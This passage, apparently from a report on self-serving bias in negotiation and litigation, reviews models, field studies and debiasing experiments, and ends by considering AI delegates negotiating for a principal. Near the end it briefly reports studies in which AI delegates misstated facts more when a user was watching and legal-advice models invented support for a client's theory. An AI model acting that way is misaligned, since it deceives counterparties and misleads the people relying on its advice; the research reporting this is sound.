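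Court records have not settled which account is right. Both predict more trials when the stakes rise or litigation gets cheaper, so those patterns don't help to choose between them. They differ more on how often plaintiffs win. Priest and Klein's model of random forecasting errors implies that plaintiffs win about half of the cases that reach trial. In the restaurant example, plaintiffs win only 30 per cent of trials, because the restaurants with bad cases have already paid. Langlais reports that two studies found a rate near 50 per cent and two others found a rate probably below 20 per cent. One later study rejected the idea that private information exists in cases that go to trial. Another found that it does exist, but probably concerns how well each side can predict the verdict rather than whether the defendant was at fault.

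### Bias combined with private information

Real disputes can involve both bias and private information, and together they can prevent settlements that neither would prevent alone. In Langlais's model, the private information is the size of the plaintiff's bias. The defendant makes a single offer without knowing how far the plaintiff overrates the case.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a neutral reader would expect an award of $30,000, and a trial costs each side $8,000. Half of all plaintiffs expect $33,000 and will accept as little as $25,000. The other half expect $39,000 and will accept as little as $31,000. The defendant is biased too and expects an award of $27,000, so it expects a trial to cost it $35,000 in all. Even the more optimistic plaintiffs expect only $12,000 more than the defendant does, which is less than the combined trial costs of $16,000, so a bargaining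 zone exists in every case.

The defendant could settle with every plaintiff by offering $31,000, but offering $25,000 looks slightly cheaper. Half of the plaintiffs would accept the lower offer, and the defendant expects trials with the rest to cost $35,000 each, for an average of $30,000 per case. So the defendant offers $25,000, and the more optimistic plaintiffs go to trial. An unbiased defendant would have known that a trial costs $38,000 on average, which raises the average cost of the low offer to $31,500. That defendant would have offered $31,000, and every case would have settled. The defendant's bias led to trials even though it was too small to close the bargaining zone.

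Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino published an earlier combined model in 2002, adding self-serving bias to Bebchuk's framework. According to Landeo, they showed that bias commits the person who receives an offer to a tough position, which makes impasse more likely. Langlais gives a more qualified summary, in which more bias in the uninformed plaintiff leads to more trials, but more bias in the informed defendant could lead to more or fewer. A defendant who overrates their own case rejects more demands, but a plaintiff who expects this may ask for less.

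Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, also object to an assumption in Farmer and Pecorino's 2002 model. People show self-serving bias when the evidence is ambiguous, but the defendant in that model knows the true chance of losing and is still biased about it. In their own model, only the plaintiff knows the financial losses, and both sides are biased about an uncertain amount, the damages a court will award for harms such as pain and suffering. Each side also wrongly believes that the other shares its view. Bias on either side makes disputes more likely. A biased plaintiff bargains harder but ends up worse off. A biased defendant firm underestimates what it will have to pay in court, so it spends too little on preventing accidents.

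These results are about models, and they change with details such as who makes the offer and who knows what. It is fairly safe to conclude that bias usually makes impasse more likely, but much less safe to conclude that every increase in bias does.

### Optimism that does not delay a deal

In a 2003 paper, the economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that two optimistic bargainers may settle immediately. In his model, they have several rounds to agree on how to divide a dollar. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer, and each overestimates their own chance of being chosen. If they haven't agreed by the end of the last round, they get nothing.

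Suppose two sides are dividing a dollar that loses 10 per cent of its value with each round of waiting. Each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of making the final offer, which would let it take nearly everything. With only two rounds, waiting for the final offer is worth about 72 cents today to each side. That adds up to $1.44, so no division of the dollar satisfies both, and they wait. With six rounds, waiting for the last one is worth only about 47 cents to each. That adds up to 94 cents, so they agree at once.

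They also agree at once in longer games. Both are just as optimistic as before about getting to make the next round's offer, but whoever makes it would have to leave the other person about 47 cents, so the right to make it has lost most of its value.

Yildiz's result counts against the claim that optimism always causes delay, but it holds only if each bargainer knows how optimistic the other is and the optimism lasts for a long time. Someone who expects the other side to become less optimistic next week has a good reason to wait until then. The result also concerns only optimism about who will have the stronger position in the bargaining. In a lawsuit, the parties disagree about what the court will award. If the gap between their predictions exceeds the costs still to come, there is no bargaining zone, meaning no deal satisfies both, and Yildiz's result does not imply that they will settle.

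### Teachers and school boards in Pennsylvania

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards. Both sides commonly argue from what comparable districts pay, but no rule says which districts are comparable. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, surveyed the presidents of unions and school boards across Pennsylvania about which districts they considered comparable to their own, and combined the answers with data on contract negotiations. As they had predicted, they found evidence that unions picked better-paying districts than boards did, and that strikes were more common where the two lists differed more in pay.

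In *Equitable Compensation*, Murray (2016) reports that average pay was 2.4 per cent higher in the districts that union presidents chose for comparison than in those that board presidents chose (*p* = 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation). This difference was more than twice the typical gap between the two sides' final offers before a strike, which was about 1 per cent.

Murray compared one Massachusetts district's 2014–15 pay scales with those of several groups of districts, each chosen by a defensible method. On the scale for teachers with a master's degree, the district paid about 5.4 per cent less than the comparison group from earlier negotiations, but only about 3 per cent less than districts with similar household incomes. A union and a board could each honestly choose a reasonable method and still disagree by more than two percentage points about the size of the pay gap.

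Autor lists several weaknesses in the Pennsylvania study. The answers may have been strategic. A union president who privately considers a poorer district comparable has little reason to write that down, and nobody paid the presidents for accuracy as the experimenters did in the motorcycle case. The study was also not an experiment, so a third factor, such as years of bad relations, may explain both the larger differences between lists and the strikes. The survey shows that the two sides listed different districts as comparable and that strikes were more common where the lists differed more, but not that agreeing on a list would have prevented any strikes.

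Park (2018) reports that teachers and school boards in Wisconsin agree to compare their district with others in its school athletic conference. When districts moved to a new conference, the negotiators changed their comparison group too. A sports league is an odd basis for setting pay, and in Murray's Massachusetts district the athletic league was such an outlier that Murray dropped it from the comparison. But a comparison group doesn't have to be an especially accurate guide to help people agree, as long as neither side gets to choose it.

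### Baseball salaries

Unlike teachers' pay talks, salary arbitration in Major League Baseball gives researchers a record of both sides' final offers and the facts behind them. If a player and a club can't agree on a salary, each submits a figure and an arbitrator has to pick one of the two. An extreme figure is risky because it makes the other side's figure look more reasonable. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* reports that more than 80 per cent of eligible negotiations end in agreement, and explains this by at least one side's dislike of risk.

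Farmer, Pecorino and Stango (2004), in *The Causes of Bargaining Failure*, studied Major League Baseball players who were eligible for arbitration from 1990 to 1993. They used public player statistics to identify offers that were unexpectedly high or low given a player's record. Aggressive offers by players tended to trigger arbitration, and the more aggressive the offer, the worse the player did financially in arbitration. Clubs did better than players overall. Players who had been through arbitration before were less likely to make unexpected offers, which suggests that they had learned from the experience.

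This pattern is what one would expect if some players overrated their cases. It fits poorly with simple models in which one side has private information, and Farmer and colleagues reject those. But they could not rule out that some players like risk. A player who knowingly takes a long shot at a big salary will also make aggressive offers, end up in arbitration more often and do worse there on average. He differs from a player who overrates his case only in what he believes about his chances, and the salary records don't contain that.

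Dickinson shows that in any study that looks only at offers and outcomes, the effects of optimism and caution about risk can hide each other. If a negotiation fails, say, a coin toss decides whether a negotiator gets $100 or $200. Someone with accurate beliefs who doesn't mind risk will accept a minimum of $150. A cautious person with accurate beliefs might accept about $146. But if the cautious person is slightly optimistic and puts the chance of getting $200 at 54 per cent, the minimum rises to about $150, the same as for the person with no bias and no fear of risk.

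To separate the effects of optimism and attitudes to risk, Dickinson measured both. Subjects first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, which showed how much risk they would accept. They then bargained for 15 rounds with the same anonymous partner, and Dickinson recorded what they expected to happen if they failed to agree. The average subject was cautious but optimistic. Optimistic subjects were significantly more likely to end in a dispute, although their tougher positions may have brought better terms when they settled. Attitudes to risk had no statistically clear effect on how often disputes occurred.

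That makes optimism the better guess for the baseball players too, but it is still a guess, because Dickinson deliberately kept the bargaining abstract, without the case details that people can read in their own favour, and professional players with agents may differ from laboratory subjects in caution and optimism. Dickinson advises reducing uncertainty about what will happen if talks fail, because that leaves less room for optimism. This contradicts an older argument that more uncertainty helps by frightening cautious people into settling.

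## What reduces the bias in human bargainers

Nobody can remove all the uncertainty about a verdict before a trial, so researchers have also looked for ways to correct how the parties judge the evidence they already have. The timing experiment suggests that people should read the file before they learn their side. But as Babcock and colleagues point out, people who have been in a road accident know from the start whether they were the victim. A practical remedy therefore has to work on people who already know their side.

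### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In the 1997 run of the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues tried such a remedy on 98 MBA students in 49 pairs. All the students learned their side and then read the file. In 23 pairs, both students then read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their case and get a worse ruling than they expected. The researchers asked these students to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down. The other 26 pairs skipped this step. Everyone predicted the award, judged what settlement would be fair and bargained under the usual rules.

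| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average prediction gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

In whole numbers, nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with a list.

Across both groups, the prediction gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not. A gap of $41,800 closed the bargaining zone after one failed round, while a gap of $6,562 left it open until the last round. Stubbornness alone could explain this difference, but not the higher settlement rate among the pairs who made a list, because the researchers chose those pairs at random.

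Listing weaknesses probably reduced the students' self-serving bias a lot, but some may have remained. Babcock and colleagues conclude that these students showed no bias, and the defendant did have the higher estimate about as often as the plaintiff. But the gaps varied widely among the 23 pairs, and the average of $4,676 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −$8,000 to $17,000. The settlement result is also fragile, because two more failures to settle among those pairs would have left a difference that turns up by chance about one time in ten.

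Besides bringing the forecasts closer together, the exercise also seems to have helped students settle when they still disagreed about the award. Pairs with larger gaps between their forecasts took longer to settle if they hadn't made a list, but not if they had. Part of the original instructions, which the published article leaves out, may help explain this. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) quotes the instructions in full. The students also read that plaintiffs' answers in this case were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', that pairs who disagreed a lot were more likely to end up in court, and that each side was holding out for what it sincerely thought was fair.

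This makes the experiment harder to interpret. A student who reads that the typical gap is $20,000 can move their own guess by $10,000 without rethinking any evidence, and one who reads that the opponent is sincere may feel less cheated by a low offer. Students may also have done what they thought the experimenter wanted, which is known as a demand effect. Babcock and colleagues discuss demand effects, but they worried that students without the list would act like biased litigants. They relied on the link between payoffs and course grades to prevent that. The grades should also have discouraged students from accepting bad terms just to please the researchers, though not from settling sooner, which saved fees.

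### Warnings, reminders and the opponent's case

The information about the bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because when Babcock and Loewenstein gave disputants only that information in an earlier experiment, they found no effect on the size of the bias or on settlement. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

A plaintiff who has just learned about self-serving bias and checks her own estimate for it finds reasons that support the estimate, such as that the driver had been drinking that day and hit the motorcycle from behind. These feel to her like facts about the accident, not like self-interest. The defendant has read the same pages and reached a much lower figure, and bias can seem to her to explain why. Psychologists call this tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself the *bias blind spot*. Jeklic (2023),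 in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found it in a large proportion of people acting as legal advisers, along with *naive realism*, the assumption that one sees things as they are.

People may not learn much from losing in court either. Babcock and colleagues think it would take many disappointing verdicts to persuade someone that the problem was their own judgment rather than unfair judges.

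Asking people to be neutral has not worked well, though the evidence is thin. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue an insider-trading case on randomly assigned sides and then predict the winner. Students who had argued for the government predicted a government win 31 percentage points more often than students who had argued for the defendant. Among those who first read a reminder to answer "as a neutral, sober observer", the difference was 26 points. But only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw the reminder, and the margin of error was 26 points either way, so a reminder could work fairly well without this experiment detecting it.

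More surprisingly, having people write an essay on the other side's point of view did not work, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, an article based on an interview with Loewenstein. The article also reports that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit", a smaller effect than the 1997 figures suggest.

### Considering the opposite

Psychologists had already found a similar pattern with other biases. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied how people with views on capital punishment judged evidence about whether it deters crime. As Stark and Milyavsky report, telling people to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially did not reduce their bias, but telling them to "consider the opposite" did. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge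 questions when they listed reasons why they might be wrong. A 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was predictable all along, shrank when people gave reasons why things could have turned out differently.

Warnings, reminders and the bonus for accurate guesses all leave people to find their own mistakes. Listing the weaknesses in their own case is a more specific task, and it is hard to do without going back to evidence they overlooked.

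That doesn't explain why the essay failed, since it also sends people back to the other side's evidence. The essay may have failed because it is a piece of advocacy. A plaintiff can write a good speech for the defence while thinking of it as what a defendant would say, and she may think of a reply to each point as she writes. But she has to accept that a fact could hurt her before she can list it as a weakness in her own case. This is a guess that the experiments did not test.

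Taking the other side's perspective can also backfire when people are competing. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 2006 study by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, in which it made people's ideas of a fair share less selfish, but the same people then took more.

Another method is to have people judge the parts of a question separately and let a formula combine them. Spamann describes a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer that eliminated the bias this way, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a driver was drunk, and then hears from a witness who saw the car swerve. If a drunk driver would swerve 60 per cent of the time and a sober one 20 per cent, the new probability is

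(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 per cent.

A person on the plaintiff's side could still skew each of these numbers, but steering toward a preferred conclusion is harder when someone else does the final calculation. Schweizer's participants were non-lawyers answering a non-legal question.

### Later tests of the list

Stark and Milyavsky came closest to repeating the 1997 experiment. They gave the motorcycle file to 468 students at 12 US law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. They raised all the sums by half, which made the judge's award $45,840. Half of the students listed the weaknesses in their client's case after reading the original instructions, minus a sentence the researchers thought was too suggestive.

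The prediction gap was $8,172 without the list and −$3,065 with it, meaning that lawyers for the plaintiff who had the list predicted slightly less than lawyers for the defendant did. This agrees with the 1997 result but adds little certainty, because the gap was already small without the list. A change that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, by the paper's figures.

Students on the two sides disagreed about a fair settlement almost as much with the list ($15,684 apart) as without it ($16,351 apart). According to Stark and Milyavsky, disagreement about fairness had predicted impasse in the first motorcycle experiment even better than disagreement about the award. If so, a list that corrects only the forecast of the award doesn't remove the larger obstacle to settlement, and it is harder to explain why the list raised the settlement rate so much in 1997.

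The results may differ partly because the questions were worded differently. The earlier experiments asked what a neutral third party would consider fair, while Stark and Milyavsky asked what the students themselves considered fair, regardless of what the judge had awarded. The 1997 article doesn't report how listing weaknesses affected fairness judgments, so the effects on those judgments can't be compared directly. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that taking the other side's perspective might improve fairness judgments more than listing weaknesses does, but they didn't test this. They also didn't study the negotiations that followed, so their experiment doesn't provide a second measurement of how the list affects settlement.

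Naming reasons they might fall short did not measurably reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 US lawyers with a case due for trial to state the minimum outcome they would consider a win, then estimate their chance of achieving at least that. Before giving the estimate, 212 of them were asked to name reasons they might fall short, though 18 declined to name any. Average confidence was 64.3 per cent both with and without this step, but only about 57 per cent of the lawyers reached their goal. With groups of this size, the researchers would probably have noticed if naming reasons had removed all seven points of overconfidence, but they could easily have missed a reduction of two or three points.

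Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers are harder to correct because they have more invested in a real case than students have in a simulated one. Other differences could matter just as much. The lawyers had already set their goal before anyone asked them for reasons, so a lawyer who took a weakness seriously could lower the estimate but not the goal. Many of their reasons also weren't about the evidence. About a quarter of the lawyers who gave reasons began with the judge or jury, for example that juries are unpredictable. A lawyer preparing for trial has presumably thought about the weaknesses already, in which case listing them brings up nothing new, so the list may mainly help people who haven't yet considered them.

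Jeklic had somewhat better results from methods that had failed before. In a study of 166 people advising one side of a dispute, claimants' advisers predicted awards 69 per cent higher than defendants' advisers did. The interventions reduced this bias without eliminating it: a warning about the bias, considering the other side's perspective, and *dialectical bootstrapping*, in which people assume that their first estimate is wrong, make a second one and average the two. So warnings and perspective-taking are probably not useless.

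### Bringing in someone neutral

All of these methods rely on biased people to correct themselves, but the parties can also ask someone neutral. In *early neutral evaluation*, an outside expert assesses the merits of a case soon after it begins. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe a 1986 evaluation of such a programme in Northern California, in which lawyers reported changing their initial view of their case after better understanding its legal and factual issues. This is encouraging, but it relies on the lawyers' own reports, and a changed view isn't necessarily more accurate.

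Lawyers seem to value a neutral opinion. In a 1980s survey about what helps cases settle, they named a settlement judge's ability to give an objective assessment more than twice as often as any other factor. But Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues say that people may dismiss a neutral opinion they don't like, and that as of 2010 the effect of outside input on lawyers' forecasts still needed investigation. They recommend mediation for the same reason they recommend neutral evaluation, again without direct evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate.

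Loewenstein would use the bias instead of trying to remove it. In the Scientific American interview, he recommends arbitration because two overconfident sides will both agree to it, each expecting to win. This can end a dispute, but neither side corrects its forecast until the ruling. It may not save money either. When New Jersey made arbitration mandatory for car accident claims, it mostly drew in cases that would otherwise have settled, and researchers found no appreciable effect on settlement rates or litigation costs. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the prospect of arbitration can even keep people from settling, because they hope for a favourable ruling.

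## Whether people who bargain for others share the bias

People who argue or bargain for someone else usually care about the result. A lawyer may earn more from a win, and even an unpaid debater wants the trophy. The most useful studies for testing whether the bias needs a personal stake therefore assign people a side and give them as little stake in the result as possible.

### Taking a side with no money on it

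Engel and Glöckner came closest to testing whether people who bargain for others share the bias. In the first of their courtroom experiments, 149 students acted as interns for one side of a theft case. They spent 20 minutes outlining that side's argument, then predicted the ruling for a €5 bonus. They were paid nothing extra if their side won. Of the prosecution interns, 64 per cent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of the defence interns. Three of the four German judges who read the case would have convicted.

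A second experiment offered a one-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction. Participants took nearly twice as long to decide, but the gap was no smaller, at 56 per cent to 40. Neither gap is statistically strong on its own. In both experiments, the bias was clear only in the faster half of participants. Thinking for longer may reduce the bias, or less biased people may take longer to decide.

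Before seeing the case, participants rated similar facts in harmless stories, such as how far to trust a bystander who was 95 per cent sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. They rated the facts again after predicting the ruling, and by then they had discounted mainly the evidence against their side. In the first experiment, the prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by an average of 125 points on a 1,000-point scale, but raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by only 10. The defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by about 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16. How often participants looked up each piece of evidence did not explain the gap in predictions.

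In a third experiment, with only 29 participants, the interns learned that they were about to make an offer in a plea bargain, so an accurate forecast would now help their own side. The prosecution interns still asked for much heavier fines than the defence interns offered, and half of the defence interns did not want to settle.

Trained experts can favour a side even when they don't have to argue for it. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, after leading them to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. They may have hoped for more work from the same client, so the experiment does not rule out every personal stake.

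### Law students in mock appeals

In a moot court competition, law students argue an invented appeal for a side they did not choose. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied such competitions at four US law schools over two years. Students overwhelmingly thought the merits favoured their own side, although organisers try to write balanced cases. Half the students had spent more than 30 hours on the case.

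Long preparation does not seem to cause the bias. According to a summary of the study by Baratz (2013), in *Attorneys Beware*, students who had spent more time on the case were not more biased. In Spamann's mock insider-trading argument, which lasted only ten minutes in most semesters, the two sides' predictions differed by about 30 points whether students had learned their side five days or half an hour earlier. Students who played the judge made predictions in between.

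Spamann points out that an average gap of 30 points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students were unbiased. In the motorcycle case, Stark and Milyavsky found that the bias was larger among law students with a high *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for a clear answer over ambiguity. For predictions of the award, the bias was statistically clear only among the 14 per cent with the highest scores on this trait. However, half of the whole sample had first listed the weaknesses in their case, which probably reduced the bias.

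These students acted as counsel, while those in the original motorcycle experiments acted as the parties. The counsel who had not listed weaknesses disagreed less about the award than the parties had (0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 and 0.76 in the earlier experiments). But they disagreed about a fair settlement almost as much as the parties in the first experiment had (0.49, compared with 0.53). So representing someone else may make people's forecasts more accurate without making their idea of fairness more neutral. Stark and Milyavsky also changed the prizes and the wording of the fairness question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

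### Competitive debaters

Debating tournaments are a good place to test skilled advocates, because organisers assign the sides at random and everyone knows it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the topic. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.

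Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the topic would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This question excluded their own debate, so their confidence in their own ability shouldn't have affected the answer. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

On average, debaters rated statements that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. The gap in confidence about the other rooms was 5.9 points. At the two online tournaments, the researchers also randomly varied the prize.

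| | Gap in factual beliefs (points) | Gap in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| €5 prize | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| €50 prize | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Less experienced debaters | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| More experienced debaters | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, but the difference could be due to chance. The prize also gave debaters little reason to correct their bias. When it was €50, their expected winnings were only about €2 lower than those of the tournament judges, who answered the same questions without having a side.

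An hour of debating also produced no statistically significant change in the gap in confidence or the gap in factual beliefs, although debaters knew more arguments for the other side afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). While preparing, they had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44 per cent of the gap in confidence but only 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs.

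These effects are roughly a fifth of the average size in earlier laboratory studies. That figure includes a third measure, donations to charities related to the topic, which barely changed before the debate. For the two belief measures alone, the figure is closer to three tenths. To explain the difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may choose topics that divide people, and that journals may favour large effects.

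The evidence gives a principal little reason to want a delegate that sincerely overrates the case. An advocate who believes in the case might be more persuasive, which would be a reason to tolerate the bias. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their side scored slightly better with the judges, but the evidence for this is weak. Eigen and Listokin found the opposite, that overconfident students argued worse. This doesn't show that overconfidence made them argue worse, because less able students may be both more confident and worse at arguing.

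### Lawyers with real cases

The lawyers surveyed by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues overestimated their chances of reaching their own goals by about seven percentage points. But as Spamann notes, lawyers choose which side to work for. Some may have taken the case because they already believed in it, so a survey like this can't show that representing a client caused the overconfidence.

In an earlier unpublished manuscript by some of the same researchers, lawyers whose fee depended on winning were as confident as the others but won only 42 per cent of their cases, compared with 56 per cent for the whole sample. The financial stake may have made their judgment worse, or they may have had harder cases. *Optimistic Overconfidence* reports that lawyers tend to rate themselves above other lawyers at predicting outcomes, so they may also be slow to notice the problem in themselves.

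*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) provides the best-known figures on how such forecasts turn out. The study compared each side's last offer with the award in 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. It counted an error when a party turned down an offer and then did no better.

| | Share of cases | Average cost of an error |
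|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's error | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendant's error | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| No error | 14.5% | – |

These numbers don't show that lawyers are overconfident, though people often cite them as proof. Suppose a plaintiff has a 30 per cent chance of winning $100,000 and the defendant offers $20,000. Leaving fees aside, a trial is worth $30,000 on average, so a plaintiff who doesn't mind risk should refuse the offer. In 70 of 100 such cases the plaintiff will get nothing, and the study would count each refusal as an error even if the lawyer had estimated the odds correctly.

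The study's averages support this reading. They imply an average award of about $536,000 across all the cases, while the defendants' last offers averaged about $112,000 and the plaintiffs' last demands about $667,000. As a group, plaintiffs did better than the offers they refused, and defendants paid less than the demands they refused, at least before legal fees. A few very large awards strongly affect these averages. The two sides could still have saved the cost of a trial by agreeing on a figure in between. Biased forecasts could explain why they didn't, but so could private information or a taste for risk. Kiser and colleagues emphasise risk, because people tend to avoid gambling with a gain but will gamble to escape a loss, which would explain why the defendants' errors were rarer and much more expensive.

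Parties who faced a penalty for a bad forecast did not make better decisions in these cases. Under California law, a party who refuses a formal offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Plaintiffs erred in 83 per cent of cases where only the defendant had made such an offer, compared with 61 per cent where neither side had. Defendants erred in 46 per cent of cases where only the plaintiff had made one, compared with 22 per cent where neither side had. Kiser and colleagues wonder whether the penalty encourages gambling. But it may have persuaded the more careful parties to settle, which would leave mostly reckless ones in a sample of cases that did not settle.

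### Answering to the people one represents

Representatives also have to answer to the people they represent. A union negotiator who makes a sensible concession can look disloyal to members who weren't in the room, and so has a reason to hold out longer than the members' interests require. Richard Klimoski and Ronald Ash published an early experiment on accountability in negotiation in 1974. In 1984, Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt found that accountability made bargaining more hostile when negotiators expected no further dealings with the other side, but helped them find mutually good deals when they expected to cooperate again. According to Pan and colleagues' summary of this research, the people represented can affect how hard a negotiator bargains and, in a 2020 study by Hillie Aaldering and colleagues, how often the negotiator behaves improperly.

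These are effects on behavior, and a negotiator can act tough for the members while privately judging the case correctly. But acting tough may also affect the negotiator's judgment. A representative who has to justify every concession spends more time thinking of arguments for one side, and the debaters who did that ended up believing their side more. None of these studies tested the full sequence from having to justify concessions to believing one's own side more.

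An AI delegate cannot lose its job, but it can still behave differently when its principal is watching. Pan and colleagues found that misconduct toward the other side, such as misstating facts, roughly doubled when a simulated user was present. Misconduct also increased when that user sent only neutral stock replies.

### How an agent can cool a dispute

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin made a respectable case in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that agents can also make disputes easier to settle. Two people in a lawsuit would often both do better by sharing information and bargaining reasonably, but each fears that the other will take advantage. They will probably never meet again, so neither has much reason to keep a promise, but their lawyers may meet many times. Hiring a lawyer known for cooperating is therefore a believable commitment to cooperate, because the lawyer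 would damage a valuable reputation by acting unfairly for one client.

This works only if other lawyers can observe the reputation and it is worth more to the lawyer than any single client's business. A lawyer who earns more from a long fight has the opposite incentive. The argument is also about conduct rather than judgment, so even a cooperative lawyer could overrate the client's case by $6,000.

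Experience might correct the forecast, but the evidence is mixed. Experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but no less bias about which side would win. In the California cases, the lawyer's experience and law school predicted errors less well than the type of case and whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it. But that study included only cases that failed to settle, so it left out lawyers who talked angry clients into fair settlements. Such lawyers may be common, since most civil cases end before trial.

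### What an AI delegate shares with human representatives

Several conditions that seem to bias human representatives also apply to an AI delegate. It usually knows its side before it reads the file, and it has to write arguments for that side and decide how much weight to give ambiguous evidence. People misjudged cases under these conditions even when they had no financial stake in the outcome and were paid only for accuracy.

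Some other likely causes of bias in lawyers don't apply to a delegate. It doesn't depend on a success fee or worry about losing the client, and it has no professional pride to protect when it tells the builder that the case is weak. But it also lacks some of the restraints on lawyers. A lawyer who keeps giving bad forecasts may lose clients, and one who hides bad news breaches a professional duty of candour.

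AI negotiators could also have reputations, though in a different form. The same model may act in thousands of disputes, so its record could be much better documented than any lawyer's. But a principal can instruct it to be cooperative in one dispute and ruthless in the next. The shop owner might therefore learn less from knowing which model the builder uses than from knowing which lawyer the builder hired.

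The wish to win is the hardest thing to separate from the role. Engel and Glöckner describe an unpublished study in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. They were told to be fair and objective but still came to want their side to win. In a related study, people who wanted this more were also more biased. An AI delegate might escape the bias if the human bias depends on that wish, unless training has given the AI something that works like a wish to win. But the delegate could be biased even without such a wish if knowing a side and arguing for it is enough to change how a reader weighs the evidence.

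## How an AI's judgment shifts toward the side it is given

When the builder hands the dispute to an AI delegate, several things could bias its judgment at once. The builder's account of the job leaves things out. The delegate knows from its instructions that the builder is the user and that it should argue the builder's case. The company that made the model trained it partly on answers that people liked. And by the tenth round of bargaining, the delegate is working from a long conversation with the builder.

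A remedy for one of these influences may do nothing about the others. A complete file would correct a one-sided account, for example, but not a habit of agreeing with the user. Researchers have mostly studied them separately and in tasks other than negotiation. Nobody appears to have given the motorcycle case to AI delegates on opposite sides, so the evidence is indirect.

### A fair reader with half the file

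Suppose a court will award the builder either the full $40,000 or nothing, and a reader who hasn't opened the file thinks the two results equally likely. The file contains ten independent, equally strong facts, five for each side. Each fact in the builder's favour is 1.5 times as likely to turn up in a case the builder would win as in one the builder would lose. This number is the fact's *likelihood ratio*. The reader multiplies the builder's odds by 1.5 for each of these facts and divides them by 1.5 for each fact that favours the owner. The two sets cancel out, leaving the builder with a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected award of $20,000.

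But the builder's account includes all five helpful facts and only one unhelpful one. A delegate that reads only this account gets odds of 1.5⁵ / 1.5 = 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is an 84 per cent chance of winning. The owner's account is slanted equally the other way, so the owner's delegate gives the builder a 16 per cent chance. The builder's delegate therefore expects an award of about $33,400, while the owner's expects about $6,600. This gap of about $26,800 is larger than the $8,000 that a trial would cost the two sides combined, so they have no bargaining zone.

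Both delegates apply the same correct rule to the facts they have, and they would swap answers if they swapped accounts, so neither prefers its own side. They go wrong by ignoring how the facts were selected. If the builder's delegate knew that the file held ten facts, and that the builder would have mentioned anything helpful, it could infer that the four missing facts favour the owner and return to 50 per cent. In a real dispute, a delegate has to guess how much is missing, and if it guesses too low, its estimate will still lean towards its principal.

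AI models sometimes accept a client's story as given. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models that advise legal clients over several rounds of consultation, and checks the advice against the court record. It found that models could start from the client's framing and then use their legal knowledge to support it, or invent support for a theory that suited the client. The client would have trouble spotting this, because the advice can look thorough and professional.

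### Swapping "me" and "them"

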